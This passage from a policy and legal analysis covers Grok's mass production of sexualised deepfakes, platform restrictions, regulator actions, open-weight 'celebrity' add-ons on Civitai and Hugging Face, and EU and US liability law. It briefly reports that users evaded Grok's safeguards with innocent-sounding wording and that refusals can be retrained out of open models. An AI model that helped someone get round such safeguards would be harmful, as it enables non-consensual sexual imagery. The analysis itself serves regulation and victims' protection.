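| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

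The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate, used the broadest definition. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and it applied that share to all the images Grok had made:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

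The Center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. This figure is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

All three groups relied on AI models to classify the pictures. The New York Times reviewed a selection by hand, and AI Forensics checked 100 images and found similar shares. None of them could tell how many of the people shown had consented. They also counted only images that the account posted publicly, so their counts leave out pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes the separate app and website had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

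These counts also don't measure how many pictures the EU now prohibits. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* presents the ban on intimate material as a response to the Grok scandal, but the ban does not cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult. A company could therefore comply and still let users make many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

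### The restrictions and their effect

xAI and X Corp. say they began investigating on 28 December. X imposed the first restriction eleven days later, on 8 January, when it limited image creation by the @Grok account to users who paid for certain premium features. Nearly all of the 4.4 million images date from those eleven days.

The number of images then fell significantly. But paying users could still undress people in pictures, as Futurism noted, and Grok's website still did so for free. In mid-January X announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for anyone. AI Forensics found that more than half of the images in its December sample showed people in minimal attire, and that the share was close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. The total had fallen too, so the number of such pictures must have fallen by a larger proportion than their share did.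 The measurement can't separate the effect of the paywall from that of the later rule, which X announced the same week.

Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The account, app and website had all been using Grok Imagine, so the difference probably came from the controls around the model. If xAI had retrained the shared model to refuse, the app would have refused too.

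Later evidence was less favourable to the company. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made content was still on the Grok platform. The same month, the Canadian commissioner acknowledged that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown how well these worked. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not date Reuters' tests, so the results may reflect Grok's behaviour much earlier in the year.

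The group could reduce the abuse quickly, but it had assigned few people to the task. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### Investigations of a single group

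Several authorities found that their powers covered only part of the problem, even though they did not have to work out which company in a long chain was responsible. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January and decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. British online safety law restricts Ofcom's power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had dealt with the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network, but not why xAI's separate app made them. In October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law.

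The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could keep its riskiest feature out of its own risk assessment by having a sister company run it.

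A Dutch court went further and faster in March 2026, in a case brought by Offlimits. The Amsterdam court prohibited the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could use it to make illegal material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The judge accepted that X had done some work but thought it unclear whether the changes were effective, The Record reports. Offlimits (2026) reads the order as worldwide in effect, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days.

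Both companies told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He found that they had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent. But he cannot issue orders or fines and would have to go to court, a process he called lengthy and expensive, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. Malaysia and other countries acted more directly by banning Grok, and some of the bans ended after the company introduced safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

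On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued the group under their consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that the group "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The company answered that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, the group could have prevented much of the abuse and chose not to.

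### Adapted models on sharing sites

When a model's weights are public, no single company can impose a restriction like X's. The most detailed study of what people do with such models is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute. It examines Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share models.

They collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant the model was for making realistic pictures of a particular person. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were small add-ons that change how an existing model behaves. According to tutorials and descriptions on the sites, making an add-on can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Some of the people depicted were not well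 known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For a closer look, the researchers took 15,349 adapted versions of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both sites. They left out versions with few downloads and labelled the rest by hand.

| Site | Versions examined | Versions for depicting identifiable people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |
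| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |

About 96% of the versions made to depict an identifiable person depicted a woman, and none of the Hugging Face descriptions the researchers read mentioned her consent.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content showing people without their explicit consent. Civitai banned images of real people in a suggestive context but did not expressly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could obey the rules by advertising such a model with innocent pictures. The stricter rule may partly explain Hugging Face's lower share, but the Civitai sample included only add-ons, the usual format for this purpose, and the two sites attract different users.

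The study measures how available these models are, not how much abuse they cause. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models, and a picture of a celebrity need not be sexual. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models were tagged "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Uploaders had good reason to avoid the tag "nude", since it would have made removal more likely.

Civitai has since banned content depicting real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites a May 2025 report on the ban by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media. The report's headline called the ban a major blow to the trade. Hawkins and colleagues stopped counting in December 2024, so their figures cannot show the ban's effect. Repeating their search would show how many models disappeared from Civitai, but a fair test would also have to look for the same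 files elsewhere. People can also get such images on other sites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan board where users request sexual images and others supply them, and collected 3,661 threads in 41 days.

### Four points of control

Companies can intervene when they train a model, decide how it responds, run it for customers, or list it for download. Publishing the weights affects each of these interventions differently.

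| Point of control | Who controls it | What remains possible once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | Others can teach the model what the developer left out |
| Model behaviour | Model developer, sometimes an adapter | Users can retrain the model to remove refusals |
| Filters in a hosted service | Company that runs the service | People can run the model on their own computers without filters |
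| Removal of adapted models or apps | Sharing site or app store | Existing copies still work, and uploaders can move to another site |

*Training data.* Removing sexual images before training should make a model worse at drawing naked bodies. A large company can afford to check the images, but filtering protects people only if nobody later trains the model on the kind of material that was removed. Hawkins and colleagues found 619 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux with names that advertised sexual content. Those on Hugging Face had about 700,000 downloads a month, roughly a tenth of all downloads in the sample from that site, so people who want a model that draws nudity don't need to train one. Filtering also doesn't remove a model's ability to preserve a real person's face in an edited picture, which legitimate photo editing requires too.

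*Model behaviour.* Refusals can stop people who use a model without modifying it. But most of the Hugging Face tools that the European watchdog tested did not refuse even a plain request. Grok had some safeguards in December, but the companies say users got round them with innocent-sounding words. This evidence covers complete products, so it does not show whether the model's training or a separate filter failed. To find out, testers would have to run the model with and without its filters. They can do this with downloadable models, but they would need xAI's cooperation to do it with Grok.

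*Filters in a hosted service.* The share of Grok's images showing minimal attire fell from more than half to about a tenth, which is the clearest evidence that a company can reduce this abuse in a service it runs. The company can also check the finished picture, which helps when users disguise their requests, because a picture of a naked person looks the same whatever words produced it. The failures that Reuters reported and the Canadian commissioner's doubts show that filters do not always work. Whether a given failure rate would be legally adequate is a separate question. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters often do little to prevent abuse of open models, because users can run those models on their own devices without restrictions.

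Sharing sites can enforce a rule when they look for violations themselves. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The site had said that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and removed another five to ten models a month. These are the site's own figures, and the researchers relied on names and descriptions, which a careful uploader could disguise. Still, the same site hosted thousands of celebrity models and did not enforce its rule on those thoroughly.

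Sites could also focus on a few accounts. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Cutting off payments on the site would probably achieve less, because tips for all the models totaled only about $1,500.

Removing images that have already been made is harder than removing the tool that makes them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open its image.

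### Control before and after release

The Grok case mainly supports duties on whoever runs a service, including a small firm with a web page in front of somebody else's model. It is weaker evidence that model makers are best placed to prevent abuse, because xAI both made the model and ran the service, and the restrictions that reduced the abuse applied to the @Grok account. If the scandal had happened in autumn 2024, when Grok's images came from another company's model, the group could still have put the feature behind a paywall, blocked requests and checked the results. It would have needed the other company's help only to retrain the model.

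A model maker has more power to prevent abuse when it keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to app developers, as xAI does. Every picture passes through the model maker's computers, so one filter could protect people from every app built on the model. Closing an account could shut down a nudification site that depended on it. But the model maker may not know what consent an app has obtained, so a hospital's app for planning surgery might need different treatment from a general photo editor. The model maker and the app developer can both prevent abuse, so there is a good case for giving both of them duties.

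Developers largely lose control of downloadable models at release. A developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Its responsibility therefore has to rest on what it did before release, and the study of Civitai suggests that the decision to publish matters. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month the first Flux model appeared. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded that month were made to depict identifiable people. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the increase, though Hawkins and colleagues think its better pictures and cheaper adaptation contributed.

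A developer can object that withholding its model would have achieved little. Stable Diffusion was already public, and the researchers found almost 800 versions of it on Civitai that depicted identifiable people. This objection is reasonable if the developer's model is no better at undressing people in photographs than those already available, but much weaker if it makes convincing results easier or cheaper to produce. In that case, the developer could test how readily the model undresses people and delay publication if it did so too easily.

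After release, the companies with the most control are those that distribute adapted models and those that run them for customers. Mantzarlis and Shultz found nudification sites using a model labelled Qwen. Alibaba can't take back an open-weight model, but the sites' operators can filter pictures, just as X can. They have no reason to, however, because they sell the undressing of people as a service. Evidence that filters work in a hosted service therefore shows that such operators deserve blame, but it does not show how to make them stop.

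The two kinds of tool may also endanger different people. Grok needed only one photo, so almost anyone with a profile picture is a possible target. The add-ons on Civitai usually needed 20 or more pictures of the same person, so their likelier targets are people whose photos are easy to collect, including the many teenagers who have posted far more than 20. When somebody downloads an add-on and runs it on their own computer, no service provider can block the request or close the account. Only safeguards built into the model before release could still prevent the abuse, and the user may be able to remove them.

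## Can liability law reach the actors that classification misses?

If a man downloads an adapted model and makes a fake nude of his neighbour, it might be that neither he nor the people who supplied his tools have breached the AI Act. Supporters of liability law think this matters less than it seems, because a court can decide who should pay once somebody has been hurt, so legislators don't have to predict every use of a general model. Sceptics doubt that a victim can find the right company, prove her case and collect the money.

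Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued for liability in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, while the Act was still a draft. They said that detailed rules set in advance encourage companies to "game the system". They would keep bans on systems that society finds unacceptable, but replace the high-risk rules with a duty to correct unlawful results quickly. The developer and deployer of a continuously updated system would share this duty, and the developer could not pass it to customers by contract.

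Liability would depend on where a problem comes from. If a car park uses a camera to read number plates, the developer should be liable for errors after a country changes its plate design, and the car park should be liable if somebody gets in with a fake plate. If users manipulate a chat system that keeps learning from them, both the developer and the company running it should be liable. By that reasoning, xAI and X would share liability for users' manipulation of Grok. With open-source AI, liability would fall mainly on whoever adapts it for a specific purpose. The paper is mostly about faulty data and manipulation, so it offers less guidance on a site whose owner intends the harm.

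### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it through a website. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

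The images Grok generated in the winter of 2025–26 came too early for the new rules to apply. A nudification site already on the market also stays under the old directive, at least until its operator substantially modifies it. Switching to a far more capable model might count as a substantial modification.

### A victim who never used the product

Suppose a student's classmate uses a nudification site to make a fake nude of her and shows it to half their course. The fact that she has never visited the site doesn't prevent a claim, because the directive protects any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product. The site's operator also cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the classmate's part in the harm.

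Proving the right kind of damage may be harder. The directive covers harm to psychological health only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. If the student develops depression, she can claim for therapy and lost income, and for her suffering if national law allows it. If she is humiliated and avoids her classmates but does not become ill, she has no claim under the directive, because an invasion of privacy alone is not enough. She would have to rely on national law or data protection law. The AI Act's new bans do not affect national remedies for a person's image, privacy and dignity, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union.

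She must also show that the site is defective. A site that does exactly what it promises can still be defective, because the test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a line in the terms of use forbidding nudes would not protect the operator.

The operator could still object that it doesn't have to design its product for criminals. One recital extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and another refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Undressing a classmate in a photo is predictable, but it may well be illegal. The student can reply that manufacturers remain liable when an intruder exploits a security weakness, even though the intrusion is often a crime too. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires.

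The AI Act's ban could help the student. If a product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the damage that occurred, a court must presume that the product is defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Legislators justified the ban partly by citing the lasting psychological harm these systems can cause. An operator might argue that a prohibition is not a safety requirement, but that argument is weak because the ban depends on whether safeguards are missing. The liability rules therefore work better for her because legislators have already decided which systems are unacceptable. Without the ban, she would have to persuade the judge that the public is entitled to expect a filter.

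Her main practical difficulty may be finding out which site made the picture. The directive's presumptions help link a known product's defect to the damage, but they don't identify the product. The classmate's phone or bank statement might show which site it was. If she has a defendant and a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, which could include the server logs and the fixed instruction that outside testers cannot see. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

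### The rest of the chain

If the site's operator has no money, the student will look for somebody else to sue. The directive makes this easier than the AI Act does, because each liable company can owe her the full amount and has to recover the others' shares itself.

| Actor | Position under the directive | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | It can blame the design of the app |
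| Adapter | Manufacturer, if the change is substantial and the supply commercial | Non-commercial open-source releases are exempt |
| Site company | Manufacturer of the finished product | It may be anonymous or abroad |
| Server or payment firm | Usually no role | Its own service is not defective |
| App store | Liable like a distributor in some cases | It can often escape by naming a company in the EU |
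| Private user | Outside the directive, but may be liable under national law | He may be unable to pay |

A component can be intangible, so a model inside an app should qualify as one, and its developer is liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. The developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the app's design. Here the developer would point to the site's fixed instruction to remove the clothes, and the student would answer that the model follows the same instruction from anyone. A court would then have to decide whether a general model is defective because it undresses people in pictures on a plain request, or whether only the finished app needs a safeguard against this. The answer may differ for a developer that runs the model on its own servers and could have filtered every picture.

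Liability law reaches someone who adapts a model more easily than the Commission's one-third rule on computing power does. Under the European Union's directive, someone who modifies a product and supplies it commercially can become its manufacturer if the change increases the risk and alters the product's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. Training an image model to undress people could meet that test, even if it took only one day on one chip. The test applies only where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own. A defendant might argue that the one-third rule is such a threshold, but that rule is only a non-binding indication.

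Many adapters will escape liability because they give their work away. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a paid site is liable for the model's defects, but the hobbyist who made it is not. So the neighbour in the opening example could probably sue only the man who made the picture, unless somebody had sold him the model.

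A large company that publishes model weights for free is a harder case. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, and a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid servers arguably has a commercial motive. But posting open-source software in a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. Courts will have to decide how much the company's wider business matters.

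An app store may have to pay if its page would lead an average consumer to believe that the store, or a trader under its control, provides the app. The victim can then ask the store to identify a liable company established in the EU. If the store can't do so within a month, it is liable. This could put useful pressure on the store when the developer is in Hong Kong and has no European representative. But most stores show the developer's name beside the app, which makes the first condition hard to meet.

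### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. As Kretschmer and colleagues describe it, a claimant could have demanded evidence from the provider of a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between the provider's fault and the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

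The presumption could have helped people whose privacy or dignity was harmed, since national fault law often covers such injuries and the Product Liability Directive does not. The right to evidence would have been less useful against nudification sites because it applied only to high-risk systems, and undressing people in images is not a high-risk use. The proposal would therefore have repeated a gap in the Act's classification in liability law. Victims who sue for fault now depend on 27 sets of national rules.

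### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

American courts have spent four decades deciding, mostly in copyright cases, when the supplier of a general tool is responsible for what its customers do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the three main Supreme Court decisions.

*Sony v. Universal* (1984) concerned the Betamax video recorder. Some people used it to make illegal copies, but many recorded a programme only to watch it later. The court held that the seller of a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" is not liable for what buyers copy. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned a file-sharing program that also had lawful uses. The court held its distributor liable for encouraging infringement, for example by marketing the program to users of the music-sharing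 service Napster.

In *Cox v. Sony* (25 March 2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $1 billion verdict that record companies had won against an internet provider. The provider had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court held that a supplier is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not merely because it knew that some customers would infringe.

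The developer of a general image model resembles the maker of the video recorder, since people use the model for birthday cards and product pictures. A wrapper developer who advertises undressing resembles Grokster. An adapter who makes a model that only undresses people offers something tailored to abuse, even without advertising it. Server and payment firms are in Cox's position and, by analogy, would not be liable merely because they kept a customer after complaints. This is close to dividing responsibility by purpose, but the court in *Grokster* looked at the distributor's conduct as well as its description of the product.

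The comparison with the video recorder suits open weights fairly well, because the developer loses control when somebody downloads them, but it suits a hosted model badly. Sony's customers made their own recordings, whereas xAI's computers produced each of Grok's pictures and Grok's account posted them on X. *Cox* limits liability for other people's infringements, but xAI's opponents can argue that the company's own product caused the harm.

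The court in *Cox* also left unchanged the separate rule of vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement it could have stopped. The lower court had found that Cox did not profit directly, because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded. An app store that takes a share of every payment for a nude picture would find it harder to argue that it does not profit directly.

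The copyright analogy is weakest as a guide for legislators. Judges developed these rules without detailed instructions from Congress, and in *Cox* they were unwilling to extend them. Two justices agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, and left internet providers little reason to act against repeat infringers. A legislature can choose differently. California's AB 621 takes nearly the opposite approach to *Cox*, since a company can be liable if it keeps supporting a deepfake pornography service after receiving evidence. The EU's ban also goes beyond *Sony*, because an image assistant with many lawful uses is still illegal if its provider leaves out adequate safeguards.

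### Victims' suits against xAI

Most of the prominent suits against an AI developer over sexual images concern Grok. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued early, arguing among other things that Grok is a defective product. That claim is partly a way to avoid Section 230, because it concerns the company's own design work rather than material from other people.

On 23 January 2026, a woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, recounts that she had posted a photo of herself fully clothed on X and found a day later that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), such images "can never be erased". The case had survived two procedural challenges by the end of September. Kim (2026),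 in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported on 30 July that a judge let the plaintiffs proceed under pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the court also refused to pause the case or send it to Texas.

The dispute over Texas matters for people who never used the product, because a company can hardly hold them to terms they never accepted. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that since November 2024 X has directed users to sue it in northern Texas. But one plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and those pictures did not appear on X.

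Another class action, from March 2026, is more relevant to companies that supply models to others. The suit alleges that xAI profited from abuse images of real children partly by licensing its image generator to third-party apps, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), published by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that brought the case. If the case reaches judgment on that point, it could show whether an American court will hold a model maker responsible for images people make through another company's app.

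Other plaintiffs have followed:

- In August, a Wyoming woman joined a suit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a childhood photo of her, according to Mullick (2026), in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*.
- A proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data. Disclosure of xAI's records could test this in a way no outside researcher can.
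- On 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over images that put her in lingerie and removed her hijab, as Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

These allegations are unproven, but Al-Khatahtbeh's case shows an advantage of liability over a list of prohibited outputs. The EU's ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexual activity, so a picture altered only to remove a woman's hijab falls outside it. A court can consider how such a picture affected the woman in it.

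xAI has meanwhile tried to put the blame on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Users who do this deserve to be sued, but few of them could compensate many victims.

### Operators that victims cannot find

xAI is a convenient defendant, with a known address and plenty of money. The operators of dedicated nudification sites are often neither known nor within reach. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued ClothOff, which a classmate had allegedly used to undress her in a beach photo. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that she named a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk. A clinic at Yale Law School represents her and wants the court to shut the service down and order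 the deletion of all its images. Even locating the defendants has been difficult, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*. Both main app stores had removed ClothOff, but it was still available on the web and through Telegram.

A suit in Pennsylvania has a similar problem. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school and several AI companies they could not name over fake images of at least 59 girls (Law360, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). The school is easy to identify, so it may end up as the main defendant even though it made neither the model nor the app.

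Liability therefore tends to reach general services run by large companies better than sites built for abuse, even though the purpose of those sites is much easier to prove. Even an operator that victims can find may treat the occasional judgment as a business cost. Suppose a site charges €2 a picture, each picture shows a different person, and one victim in 10,000 wins €10,000. The expected damages are €1 a picture, so the site still makes money.

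Defenders of liability can reply that courts can issue orders as well as award damages. The charity Offlimits summoned xAI before a Dutch court on 24 February, in proceedings meant for urgent orders (Offlimits, 2026), and the next month the court prohibited the digital undressing of Dutch residents. San Francisco's suit has led to two settlements and closed 11 sites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. But a charity and a city attorney brought those cases, and a student with no lawyer is less likely to get such an order, particularly against an operator she cannot name.

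Under the Product Liability Directive, if a victim gets nothing because nobody can be held liable or because those who are liable are insolvent, a member state may compensate her from a special scheme, preferably without public money. A state could fund the scheme with a levy on companies that sell image generation, and lower the levy for those whose safeguards test well. Without that reduction, careful companies would be paying for harm caused by nudification sites. No state has to create such a scheme, and a victim without a recognised illness would probably still not qualify.
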